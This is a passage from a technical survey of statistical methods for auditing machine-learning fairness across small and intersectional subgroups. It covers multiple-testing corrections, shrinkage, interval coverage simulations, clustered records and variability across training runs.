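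A permutation test needs no formula. A computer shuffles the group labels among the people in the test set thousands of times and records the largest gap each time. If only 1% of the shuffled gaps are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Roy and colleagues, whose audit of simulated patients appeared in the previous section, shuffle labels separately among patients with and without the disease, because the true positive rate is calculated from the first group and the false positive rate from the second. A permutation test checks whether groups perform equally, but it doesn't provide a range for the size of the gap.

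### False alarms across many tests

Auditors who test each group separately face a similar problem. If an algorithm treats 58 groups equally and the auditor runs an independent test on each at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 95%.

The number of possible groups also grows exponentially with the number of protected attributes, while the number of people in each group falls, as *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) points out. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups if every attribute is specified, and over 59,000 if any of them may be left unspecified.

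The Bonferroni correction divides the error level by the number of tests. With 58 groups, each test uses 0.05/58, or about 0.0009, and the probability of one or more false alarms in the whole audit is at most 5%. The matching intervals extend 3.33 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, so they are 1.7 times as wide. Keeping the original width would take almost three times as many people, which is a modest increase for 58 tests but hard to achieve for small groups.

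False discovery rate control provides a weaker guarantee: it limits the average share of false alarms among the groups that the auditor flags, often to 10%. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if no disparity exists. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 10%/m, the second with 2 × 10%/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. The auditor then finds the last p-value below its limit and flags that group and every group before it.

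With ten groups, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.018, 0.035, 0.060 and then five larger than 0.2, the procedure flags four groups. A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% level flags two. The extra flags come with a weaker guarantee, because the 10% is an average over many audits, and all the flags in any one audit could be wrong.

Both corrections need trustworthy p-values, and the smallest groups often produce bad ones. In a test on census data, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) compared the common Wald test, which divides a gap by its estimated standard error, with a likelihood ratio test, which compares how well two explanations fit the data. For groups with at least 30 positives, the two typically agreed. For groups with fewer than ten, the estimated standard error often collapsed toward zero, and in the most extreme tenth of cases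 the Wald statistic was around 40 times too large. Out of roughly 1,491 tests at each setting, the Wald test flagged 41 to 57 disparities that the other test did not, and never missed one that the other flagged. No correction for multiple tests can repair an error of 40 times. (The size-adaptive test of Ferrara and colleagues avoids it by switching methods for small groups.)

Ranking groups by the size of their gaps cannot replace significance testing. Across the 15 attributes that Roy and colleagues audited, the correlation between an attribute's raw gap and the number of diseases for which the gap was significant was only 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap detectable with the data.

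### Choosing what to print

These corrections assume that the auditor discloses every test. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) simulated 100 people, each with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes, and an algorithm whose 75% accuracy did not depend on those attributes. Some attributes inevitably showed large gaps and others showed none. A critic could publish only the large gaps and the developer only the attributes without gaps, each with correctly calculated 95% intervals.

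They also analyzed a model that predicts how much medical care people use, testing it on 134 yes-or-no attributes from an American survey. The table gives the gaps by race, with the usual confidence intervals and with intervals corrected for 134 tests.

| Measure | Gap | Usual 95% interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity (true positive rate) | −12.1 points | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
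| Error rate | −6.4 points | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Statistical parity (selection rate) | −8.4 points | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

Two of the three gaps stop being significant. Meding and Hagendorff present this as a reason to adjust intervals, but it also shows how a developer could abuse the adjustment. A company that wants to find no disparity can test a hundred irrelevant attributes and then correct for them. Almost any audit would include race, and correcting for the other 133 attributes widened the intervals for race by about 80%. If the auditor had declared race and these three measures in advance and corrected for three tests, the interval for the error rate would have run from about −10.9 to −1.9.

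The choice of measure is harder to regulate. Meding and Hagendorff calculated 12 fairness measures by race for the same model. Four indicated a bias against white people and eight a bias against Black people. In another simulation, they made the algorithm's accuracy differ by 70 percentage points between two groups, yet three measures showed no significant gap. One of these was statistical parity, which an algorithm can satisfy by selecting equal shares of two groups, even if it chooses the wrong people in one of them. Wider intervals would not have helped, because each measure was correct for what it measures.

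They recommend that auditors choose the attributes and justify the measures before looking at the data, ideally in a public registration, and label anything found later as exploratory. This works for researchers, but a company that audits its own product in private can register its plan after seeing the results, and readers would struggle to detect this.

### Simultaneous bounds, certificates and flags

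Cherian and Candès give a method for auditing many groups, including overlapping ones, with statistical guarantees. They define a disparity as a group's average on some measure minus a target, such as the average for everyone. An auditor may want to *certify* that a group's disparity is tolerable or *flag* it as too large. A false certificate could leave people exposed to harm, whereas a false flag mainly leads to an unnecessary investigation. Their method therefore keeps the probability of even one false certificate below a set level, but controls only the false discovery rate for flags.

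For certification, they compute bounds that hold for every group at once. The bootstrap can do this, although it fails for the largest gap, because here the computer looks for the largest *error*:

1. It draws a new sample of people, with replacement, from the whole test set.
2. For each group, it subtracts the original disparity from the disparity in the new sample. The result imitates that group's sampling error and is centered near zero whatever the true disparity is.
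3. It multiplies each error by a weight that is smaller for smaller groups, and records the largest result.
4. After several hundred repetitions, it takes the 90th percentile of the recorded values (for 90% confidence).

To get each group's lower bound, the auditor divides this percentile by the group's weight and subtracts the result from the group's observed disparity. In about 90% of audits, the largest weighted error stays below the percentile, so all the bounds are correct together. Upper bounds work the same way. The auditor may therefore choose which groups to discuss after seeing the results, which removes one of the opportunities for fairness hacking.

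Without weights, the large errors in the smallest groups would determine the margin for every group. The simplest weight is the square of the group's share of the data, but it widens the margins of small groups too much. Halving a group's size quadruples its margin, whereas the ordinary standard error formula increases it by a factor of only 1.4. Cherian and Candès use a second version that restores the ordinary rate for groups above a chosen size (1% of the data in their examples), but it makes the bounds somewhat wider for the largest groups.

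The guarantee is only approximate in small samples. In simulations with a 90% target, all of the second version's bounds held together in 82% to 84% of trials with 100 people and in 88% to 91% of trials with 1,600. A certification audit of 1,275 groups took under seven seconds on a laptop, so computing time is not an obstacle.

An auditor who needs only a yes-or-no answer for each group can use a simpler certificate. In one simulation with a 10% error limit, 15% of the groups that qualified for a certificate received one when the test set had 100 people, and 71% did when it had 1,600. A missing certificate in a small audit is therefore very weak evidence about the algorithm.

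To flag groups, the auditor uses the bootstrap to estimate a standard error for each group, calculates a p-value for a test of whether the disparity exceeds the tolerance, and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. When Cherian and Candès audited 89 groups in Californian income data with the false discovery rate limited to 10%, the actual rate was at most 4.5%. This suggests that few flags are false, but it doesn't show how many disparities are missed, because an auditor who flagged no groups would have a false discovery rate of zero.

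Cherian and Candès used both methods in their COMPAS audit. The company behind the tool had argued that its high-risk label is at least as reliable for Black defendants as for white ones. The audit supported this claim, finding with 90% confidence that, among 2,525 defendants with that label, the reoffending rate was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants. Because this comparison involved only one group, it needed no special method. They then computed simultaneous intervals for 58 combinations of race, sex and age, which supported the company's claim for several groups of Black defendants but not all.

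The flags suggest that age matters as well as race. The method flagged younger Black defendants and nearly every group under 25 as having false positive rates more than 5 points above average. (The paper reports 58 groups in this analysis in one place and 48 in another.) In a separate search for groups whose high-risk labels were unusually unreliable, it flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25. ProPublica's original comparison by race would not have revealed these differences by age and sex.

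Many groups in such an audit, nearly always including the smallest ones, receive neither a certificate nor a flag. The method describes this uncertainty accurately but cannot reduce it.

### Borrowing information from other groups

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) begin *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* with a typical example of how little data small subgroups can have. Their test set of 5,000 diabetes patients included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80 and only six were both Hispanic and over 80. Of the 32 combinations of race, age and sex, eight had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25.

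Six Hispanic women over 80 are too few to show much about how well an algorithm performs for that group, but its results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80 may help. Several methods use this information by moving each group's estimate toward a common value, which statisticians call shrinkage. In the simplest formula, the result for a group of n people gets a weight of n/(n + λ), where the analyst chooses λ, and the overall average gets the remaining weight. *MESD* (2026) uses this formula to compare how stable an algorithm's explanations are for different groups.

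A Bayesian hierarchical model can learn the amount of shrinkage from the data. It assumes that the groups' true rates are themselves spread around an average with some variance τ². The weight on a group's own result is then

τ² / (τ² + squared standard error)

Suppose the average accuracy is 0.90 and the groups' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A group of 25 people scores 0.72. Its squared standard error, calculated at the average accuracy, is 0.0036, so the weight on its own score is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0036), or 41%, and the model's estimate is 0.83. For a group of 400 with the same score, the weight would be 92% and the estimate 0.735.

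Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, propose hierarchical models as an alternative to Bonferroni. Classical corrections widen the intervals without changing the estimates, while a hierarchical model moves the estimates toward each other. If the groups hardly differ, the estimate of τ² is small and most of the apparent gaps disappear. In the earlier six-group example, the estimate of τ² is the corrected variance, about 0.0001. Each score then keeps about 11% of its distance from the average, which shrinks the 9-point gap to about 1 point.

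Herlihy and colleagues instead fit a regression to the groups' observed results. It includes a term for each race, age band and sex, a term for each of the 32 combinations, and seven patient characteristics, such as earlier hospital visits. A penalty pushes the terms toward zero unless they improve the predictions enough. The regression reproduces the raw results if there is no penalty, and gives every group the same estimate if the penalty is very heavy. They set the penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly hides part of the data and checks which setting predicts the hidden part best.

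To test this, the researchers treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so that they knew the true rates, and drew 20 test sets of 5,000. For six measures, including accuracy, AUROC and the false negative rate, structured regression was substantially more accurate than the raw results. The improvement was largest for groups of 25 or fewer. Two older shrinkage methods did almost as well, but the researchers knew of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for them.

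The intervals improved much less than the estimates. Those from structured regression were at most about 20% narrower than the ordinary ones, which is equivalent to having roughly 50% more data and helps little when a group has only six patients. Their coverage was close to the stated level, whereas a competing Bayesian method produced narrower intervals that missed the true value too often.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) also borrows information from other users of the same algorithm. A hospital auditing a purchased model could use other hospitals' summary results, without their patient records, to decide how strongly to shrink its own estimates. In tests on speech recognition and tabular data, adding results from just one other user improved accuracy. Because the hospitals' patients may differ, the method uses the data to determine how much weight to give the outside results.

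### When shrinking hides a harm

A fairness audit is meant to find the group that differs from the rest, but shrinkage makes that group look more like the others. If the algorithm's true accuracy for the group of 25 above is 0.72, the model's estimate of 0.83 understates the shortfall by more than half. Even if the auditor knew τ² exactly, the 95% interval would be about 0.75 to 0.90, which excludes the true value. The model treats an accuracy of 0.72 as nearly impossible because it is 3.6 standard deviations below the average on the assumed bell curve. Coverage can be good on average over all groups and still be poor for the few unusual ones.

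Herlihy and colleagues' reanalysis of five commercial speech recognition systems shows the effect in real data. Black men had the highest word error rates and white women the lowest, and structured regression moved the estimates for both groups toward the average. The estimates moved further when the researchers treated the data as coming from 105 speakers rather than as 4,282 independent recordings.

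One reply is that the raw figure is often worse. Most small groups with alarming scores got them partly by chance, so an auditor who believes every such score will spend effort on noise. Structured regression also has a separate term for each combination of attributes, so enough data from a badly served group will overcome the penalty, though this doesn't help a group that never has enough data.

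Goodness-of-fit tests check this more directly. The auditor fits one model in which the separate effects of race and sex add up, and another that also allows an extra effect for each combination. If the second fits significantly better, the separate effects of race and sex do not explain the errors that Black women, for example, face, and the auditor should not shrink their result toward the additive pattern. For the speech systems, the extra effects were significant when the test treated every recording as independent. With speakers as the unit, race and sex each mattered, but the extra effects were no longer significant.

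Like the audit it is meant to check, the test has trouble detecting differences when groups are small, because the extra effects are interactions, which are hard to detect, and small groups contribute the least evidence. For the diabetes model, the tests found differences between groups in selection rate, false positive rate and accuracy, but none in the false negative rate, the share of patients needing help who would not have received it. Herlihy and colleagues attribute this null result to small samples and say they do not interpret it as equal performance. The test can also give false alarms. In one of four artificial datasets, the outcome depended only on the number of diagnoses, but the test still found a significant interaction between age and race.

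An auditor who uses shrinkage can at least report the raw counts beside the adjusted estimates. Readers would then see that the adjusted estimate of 0.83 came from 18 correct predictions out of 25, and could decide whether to look for more people from that group.

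## Simulations of how well interval methods work

Most of the interval formulas in the previous sections are approximations that improve as samples grow, but the groups that matter most in an audit are often small. Researchers test these approximations on simulated data, where they know the true value.

### Testing coverage

To test an interval method, researchers choose a true value, such as an accuracy of 90%, and simulate thousands of test sets from a population with that accuracy. They compute an interval from each test set and record the share of intervals that contain 90%, which is called the coverage. For a 95% interval, coverage should be close to 95%. They also record the average width, because an interval of 0 to 100% would always contain the true value but be useless.

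For a simple rate, an exact calculation can replace the simulation. Suppose each test set has 20 people and the true accuracy is 90%. The simple (Wald) interval contains the true accuracy if the algorithm gets between 14 and 19 people right, which happens in 87.6% of test sets. Nearly all the failures occur when the algorithm gets all 20 right, which makes the estimated standard error zero. Wilson's interval contains the true accuracy for any result from 16 to 20, so its coverage is 95.7%.

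The researcher also has to define the true value that the interval should cover. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) simulated the gap between two groups' average predictions. The usual intervals had roughly the right coverage for the gap of the model under test, but not for the disparity in the population that supplied its training data. When that population had no disparity, a larger test set could lower coverage of the population value, because it narrowed the interval around a false pattern that the model had learned. An audit of a particular product needs coverage only for the gap of the product's own model.

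### The medical imaging study

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested interval methods on 456 combinations of a model and a task, half for classification and half for segmentation. Earlier simulations mostly drew data from textbook distributions such as the bell curve, but almost none of these fitted the real results. André and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth distribution to each model's results on each task and treated it as the true population. From each population they drew 10,000 test sets at every size from 10 to 250 cases, and 3,500 at sizes up to 5,000 for a few classification measures.

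The simulations compared three versions of the bootstrap. The percentile version takes the middle 95% of the resampled values. The "basic" version reflects those values around the original estimate. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) version shifts the limits to correct for bias and skewness, and is the default in SciPy, a widely used Python library.

With ten cases, the median coverage for accuracy was close to 95% for Wilson's interval, 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for BCa. These differences were meaningful only below about 25 cases. The Wald interval performed poorly, and the "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary. The basic bootstrap was nearly always the worst of the bootstrap methods. BCa often did best for averages in small samples, but its coverage for the median score fell as the test set grew. André and colleagues found the percentile bootstrap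 the most reliable version overall.

Some methods guarantee at least 95% coverage at any sample size without assuming anything about the shape of the data. The best-known method, based on Hoeffding's inequality, typically produced intervals more than three times as wide as the ordinary ones.

Good coverage usually required fewer cases than narrow intervals did. The percentile bootstrap needed about 50 cases to reach 94% coverage for accuracy, and about three times as many for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. In classification, an interval 10 percentage points wide typically required about 250 cases. A width of 5 points required about 1,000 cases for balanced accuracy and more than 1,000 for AUROC.

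Coverage was far below normal for a few combinations. With test sets of 50 cases, all of these failures for accuracy and 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy occurred on datasets in which some classes were much rarer than others. Fairness audits often have the same imbalance, with few positives in the smaller group.

### From a single rate to a gap

André and colleagues tested overall performance, not gaps between groups. Their interval widths are easy to convert to widths for gaps, because the variances of estimates from two separate groups add. If 250 people give an interval 10 points wide for one group's accuracy, the gap between two such groups has an interval about 14 points wide. Narrowing it to 10 points takes 500 people in each group.

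Coverage for the gap depends on the relative sizes of the groups. Suppose one group has 20 people, a true accuracy of 90% and a simple interval with 88% coverage. If the other group is so large that its accuracy is practically known, the simple interval for the gap also has 88% coverage, because all the error comes from the small group. But if both groups have 20 people and a true accuracy of 90%, the simple interval for the gap has 96% coverage by exact calculation. Both estimates are skewed in the same direction, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the skew. Results for single rates are a good guide to coverage for the gap when one group is much smaller, as in most fairness audits, but can be too pessimistic when the groups are similar in size and accuracy.

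Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested differences directly. They simulated two language models answering separate sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, which is mathematically the same as one model tested on two groups of people. The simple interval's coverage was far below its target in the small samples. A Bayesian interval, which started from the assumption that every accuracy between 0 and 1 was equally likely, had excellent coverage at every size. (They mention Newcombe's method as better than the simple one, but consider it harder to implement.)

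Bowyer and colleagues are more critical of the bootstrap than André and colleagues are. They found that, for a single accuracy, both the bootstrap and the simple interval contained the true value less often than their nominal level. Even with 100 questions, the simple interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The two papers probably differ because Bowyer and colleagues spread the true accuracies in their simulation evenly from 0 to 1, which included many near the extremes, where these methods do worst.

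That even spread also favored the Bayesian method, because it exactly matched the method's starting assumption. In further simulations with other spreads, the Bayesian interval's coverage was generally still at least as good as the simple interval's, which is reassuring but less impressive than the main result.

### Groups with no errors

If an algorithm makes no errors on a group of 20 people, the simple interval for its error rate runs from 0 to 0. The percentile bootstrap gives the same interval no matter how many resamples it uses, because every resample also consists of 20 correct results. Yet an algorithm with a true error rate of 5% would make no errors on 20 people 36% of the time, and one with a true error rate of 10% would do so 12% of the time.

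Wilson's interval runs from 0% to 16%. Its upper limit is 3.84/(20 + 3.84), where 3.84 is the square of 1.96. The Bayesian interval is almost the same, from 0.1% to 16%.

The mistake is easy to miss in an interval for a gap, because the other group's sampling error still gives the interval some width. Suppose the algorithm misses 27 of 180 positives in group A and none of 20 in group B. The gap is 15 percentage points, and the simple interval runs from about 10 to 20. This interval treats B's miss rate as exactly zero, which makes the evidence that the algorithm serves B better look stronger than it is. Newcombe's interval runs from −2 to 21, so the data are also compatible with equal miss rates.

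AUROC has a similar problem, because DeLong's formula gives a standard error of zero when every positive in a group scores higher than every negative. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox switches to another of Newcombe's methods in this case and for any group of 50 or fewer, because DeLong's intervals have very poor coverage there. Even so, the toolbox couldn't produce an interval for some subgroups in their skin cancer example.

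### The size-adaptive test

Ferrara and colleagues designed a test that compares a subgroup's selection rate with that of everyone outside the subgroup. It uses the normal approximation if at least 30 people were selected and at least 30 were not, both inside and outside the subgroup. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method, so even a subgroup of 1,000 people would get the Bayesian method if only 20 of them were selected.

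The Bayesian method first treats every possible combination of the four shares as equally plausible, then updates this assumption with the observed counts. It then draws many plausible sets of shares and calculates the gap for each. The middle 95% of these gaps form a credible interval, and an interval that excludes zero counts as a disparity.

The table shows four subgroups from a model that predicts whether Americans earn more than $50,000. The gap is the share of the subgroup that the model predicts to be high earners, minus the same share for everyone else.

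| Subgroup | People | Normal approximation | Bootstrap | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Other" race, under 18, female | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander, over 65, male | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.203 to 0.073 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| White, over 65, female | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.178 to −0.118 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| Black | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.130 to −0.098 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

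For the subgroup of two, the normal approximation and the bootstrap give an interval about one point wide. The model selected neither person, so all the width comes from the thousands of people outside the subgroup. The Bayesian interval is far more realistic at 68 points wide, but it excludes the observed gap of about −0.198. This happens because cutting off the lowest 2.5% of plausible gaps removes those where the subgroup's selection rate is closest to zero, the observed rate.

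The three methods give similar intervals for subgroups of 210 or more people. In the subgroup of 12, the model appears from the figures to have selected one person. If so, Newcombe's method would give an interval from about −0.18 to 0.16, which is close to the Bayesian result. An auditor who already uses Newcombe's method may therefore gain little from switching to the Bayesian method.

Ferrara and colleagues also tried cut-offs other than 30, using the same test on all subgroups in 20 random splits of the income data into training and test sets. They found 1,159 disparities with a cut-off of 1, which allows the normal approximation almost everywhere, and between 1,096 and 1,098 with any cut-off from 10 to 1,000. The switch therefore removed about 60 findings, and the exact cut-off hardly mattered within that range.

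These experiments used real data, for which nobody knows the true gaps, and Ferrara and colleagues report no coverage figures. The experiments show that the methods give different results for tiny subgroups, but the evidence that the Bayesian interval is closer to the truth comes from simulations such as those of Bowyer and colleagues.

In one small COMPAS subgroup, a fixed 10-point threshold flagged a disparity in roughly half of the 20 splits, while the adaptive test gave the same result in all 20. Consistency alone is weak evidence for a test, because a test that could never detect a disparity would also give the same result every time.

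Ferrara and colleagues calculated when a test loses all power. If an algorithm rejects half of all applicants, at least nine people in a subgroup of ten must be rejected before the test detects a disadvantage. If the algorithm rejects 90% of all applicants, the subgroup needs at least 35 people, all of them rejected. A run of 34 rejections would happen by chance 2.8% of the time (0.9³⁴), just above the 2.5% cutoff on each side of a 95% interval. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara's doctoral thesis, calls the subgroup sizes below such limits a "no-power zone".

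### Several records from one person

All the methods so far require independent records. If a patient contributes four X-rays and the algorithm misreads the first, it will probably misread some of the others too, so four X-rays from one patient contain less information than one X-ray from each of four patients. When everyone contributes the same number of records, the effective sample size is

records / (1 + (records per person − 1) × within-person correlation)

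If 200 records come from 50 people, with four records each and a correlation of 0.5 between records from the same person, they are equivalent to 200/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 80, independent records. The correct interval is therefore √2.5, or about 1.6, times as wide as one that treats all 200 records as independent. A 95% interval that assumes independence would contain the true value only about 78% of the time.

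For a performance gap between groups, the calculation applies to each group separately. If 10 of the 50 people belong to the smaller group, its 40 records contain only as much information as 16 independent records.

Liu and Peng (2019) tested this on simulated automatic speech recognition (ASR) errors in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*. They generated 3,000 recordings in blocks that can each represent one speaker. They then calculated intervals for the difference between two systems' error rates, using both the ordinary bootstrap and one that draws whole blocks. They generated the two systems' errors independently, so the difference behaves like a gap between two groups of different people. The table adds the coverage that the formula above predicts for the ordinary bootstrap.

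| Recordings per speaker | Correlation | Predicted coverage | Ordinary bootstrap | Resampling by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 95% | 94.1% | 94.7% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 90% | 90.1% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 78% | 76.9% | 94.0% |
| 30 | 0.05 | 79% | 78.1% | 95.2% |
| 30 | 0.4 | 42% | 41.2% | 95.9% |

The formula predicts the failures almost exactly. A correlation of only 0.05 with 30 recordings per speaker is as harmful as a correlation of 0.4 with five, so an auditor can't ignore a weak correlation if each person supplies many records.

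In simulations of repeated blood tests on the same subjects, *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* found that the ordinary bootstrap's intervals for AUROC covered the true value only 63% to 82% of the time when subjects differed strongly from one another.

In real data, the correction can be larger for a gap between groups than for a comparison of two systems. Liu and Peng (2022), in *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation*, used LibriSpeech, a standard collection of recorded speech. On its harder test set, one system had an error rate of about 10%. Resampling recordings gave an interval of 9.7% to 10.5%, while resampling speakers gave 8.4% to 12.2%, more than four times as wide. The interval for the difference between two systems only about doubled in width, because both systems processed the same speakers and part of each speaker's effect canceled.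 When an auditor compares men with women, the two groups contain different speakers and these effects don't cancel, so the larger factor is the better guide.

Liu and Peng suggest that resampling whole speakers may be too cautious. They propose an algorithm that divides each speaker's recordings into smaller blocks with similar text, and it gave intervals of intermediate width. This approach assumes that a speaker's errors on unrelated sentences are independent, which is doubtful in an audit of accents because an accent affects nearly every sentence.

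Medical datasets often contain several records per patient too. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, tested a model on 1,579 sequences of laboratory results from 390 patients, about four per patient. They calculated intervals both by resampling sequences and by resampling patients. The main figures show the intervals from resampling sequences, and the supplement shows those from resampling patients. If the within-patient correlation were 0.5, as in the example of 200 records, the intervals in the main figures would need to be about 1.6 times as wide.

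Resampling by person is now common in speech research, and *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) calls it standard practice. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026), which had only 67 participants, also resampled people with and without COPD, a lung disease, separately, so that the number in each group was the same in every new sample.

The method still needs a reasonable number of people. Liu and Peng's simulation had at least 100 blocks, and their proof that the method works requires the number of blocks to keep growing. If a subgroup has five speakers, the bootstrap can only resample those five, however many recordings each one made. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions. In small samples, even the usual correction for clusters had poor coverage, and only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own accuracy was reliable at every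 sample size.

### When identifiers are missing

An auditor can resample by person only if the data show which records belong to the same person. Dataset creators often omit this information to protect privacy, or lose it when they assemble a dataset from older collections.

In *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 1,350 endoscopy images from 158 patients but no record of which patient each image came from. They therefore treated the images as independent and acknowledged that they could not correct for multiple images from the same patient.

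The number of patients still gives a rough idea of how much wider the interval could be. One doctor in the study recognized 85% of 150 images of precancerous tissue, with a Wilson interval from 78% to 90%, but the images came from at most 56 patients. If each patient contributed about equally and the doctor was either right or wrong about all of a patient's images, the effective sample size would be 56 and the interval would run from about 73% to 92%. It could be even wider if a few patients supplied most of the images.

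Auditors can also resample the smallest groups they can identify. *A Candidate Verification Gate for Reducing False-Positive Staging*, on software that detects pressure ulcers, kept all copies of the same photograph together but could not tell which photographs showed the same patient. The resulting intervals may be too narrow, according to the paper.

If the data include personal identifiers, an auditor can also keep one record per person, as Sutariya and Petersen did with chest X-rays. In the example of 200 records, this would leave 50 independent records instead of an effective sample size of 80, but the auditor could then use any of the ordinary formulas.

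### Choosing a method, and groups too small for any

The table lists the methods with the best support. None of the simulations above tested Newcombe's method on gaps, but the table includes it because Fagerland and colleagues recommend it, as discussed in an earlier section.

| Task | Best-supported method | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for one group | Wilson, or Bayesian with a flat starting assumption | André and colleagues; Bowyer and colleagues |
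| Gap between two rates | Bayesian, or Newcombe | Bowyer and colleagues; Fagerland and colleagues |
| AUROC or balanced accuracy | Percentile bootstrap; BCa for AUROC in small samples | André and colleagues |
| F1 in small samples | Bayesian, because the bootstrap's coverage was too low | Bowyer and colleagues |
| Several records per person, many people | Bootstrap that resamples people | Liu and Peng |
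| Several records per person, few people | Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each person | Bowyer and colleagues |

A method with correct coverage can still give an interval too wide to be useful. The table below shows Wilson's interval for one group's error rate at several group sizes. For a true positive rate, the number of people includes only those whose true label is positive.

| Independent people | No errors observed | 20% errors observed |
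|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 28% | 6% to 51% |
| 20 | 0 to 16% | 8% to 42% |
| 50 | 0 to 7% | 11% to 33% |
| 100 | 0 to 4% | 13% to 29% |
| 250 | 0 to 2% | 16% to 25% |

If an algorithm makes no errors on a group of ten people, its true error rate could still be more than one in four. Even in the best case, a group needs at least 35 people for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, and at least 73 for one narrower than 5 points. An interval for a gap is usually even wider.

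An audit can still detect a very large gap in a small group. If an algorithm makes errors on 2% of a large population and on five of ten people in a subgroup, the subgroup's interval runs from 24% to 76%, enough to establish a serious problem. But with fewer than about 35 independent people, an auditor can't show that a gap is small using any standard method, and has to test more people or borrow information from other groups. Ferrara and colleagues tried the second option by basing the Bayesian method's starting assumption on the training data. The interval for their subgroup of two shrank from 68 points to about 25, but the extra precision came from the training data.

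## Experiments that train or run the same model again

The intervals in the previous sections describe one finished model tested on different samples of people. They are the right intervals for a hospital deciding whether to buy a particular version of a product. A claim that a new training method narrows the gap between groups applies to all the models the method might produce, so its interval must also account for training variability, the differences between models from repeated training runs.

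If a researcher trains *k* models and tests them all on the same people, the average result has a variance of roughly

training variance/k + sampling variance

More training runs reduce only the training part, and a larger test set reduces only the sampling part.

### A speech recognizer trained with six seeds

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, measured both parts for speech recognition. They started with Granite-Speech-2B, a released model that compresses audio and passes it to a language model, which writes the transcript. They trained it further on 460 hours of audiobooks, using five compression settings and six random seeds. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the training recordings and the dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

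One of their test sets, Fair-Speech, has 26,471 recordings labeled with the speaker's ethnicity, gender, age and other attributes. Black speakers had the highest word error rate (roughly, the share of words transcribed wrongly) at every compression setting. At the standard setting, that rate varied by 4.68 percentage points across the six seeds, while the bootstrap interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide.

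These two figures understate how much larger the variation between training runs is than the sampling error. Six normally distributed results span 2.53 standard deviations on average, whereas a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide. The standard deviation between training runs is therefore about 1.85 points and the sampling error about 0.45. One run estimates the method's error rate for Black speakers to within about 3.7 points, and six runs to within about 1.7. More runs on this test set would not reduce the sampling error, so the margin could not fall below 0.9.

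But the estimate of sampling error may be too small. Fair-Speech does not identify speakers, so Ginjala and colleagues had to resample recordings. On LibriSpeech, as described earlier, resampling speakers instead of recordings made an interval more than four times as wide. A correction that large would make the sampling error about equal to the variation between training runs.

Ginjala and colleagues then compared the effect of the seed with that of compression. Their main measure was a normalized gap, the highest group error rate minus the lowest, divided by the overall error rate. They took nine runs, with three seeds at each of three compression settings, and calculated how much of the variation in the gap came from the seed, from compression, and from the interaction between the two.

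| Attribute | Measure | From the seed | From compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Normalized gap | 85.3% | 8.3% |
| Accent | Normalized gap | 91.0% | 1.1% |
| First language | Highest rate divided by lowest | 59.1% | 15.4% |
| Gender | Normalized gap | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Age | Normalized gap | 4.9% | 90.8% |

The result for ethnicity is unlikely to be a coincidence (p = 0.009 in a test that shuffled the seed labels), but the table doesn't support a general rule that the seed matters more than the design. Ginjala and colleagues chose ethnicity as the main attribute before seeing any results, but they would have dropped the measure if the seed's standard deviation had been less than 1.5 times that of compression.

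The usual check, a test on held-out audiobook recordings, would not have revealed the problem, because the six models' overall error rates differed by only 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings unlike the training data, they differed by 8.57 points, and the model with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

### Whether the models really differ

Some of the spread between seeds could be an artifact of the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that repeated training runs vary substantially in test accuracy but very little in accuracy on the population the test set was drawn from. Runs that did well on one test set did no better than average on a second. Each run gets different borderline cases wrong, and in a finite test set these errors don't quite balance out.

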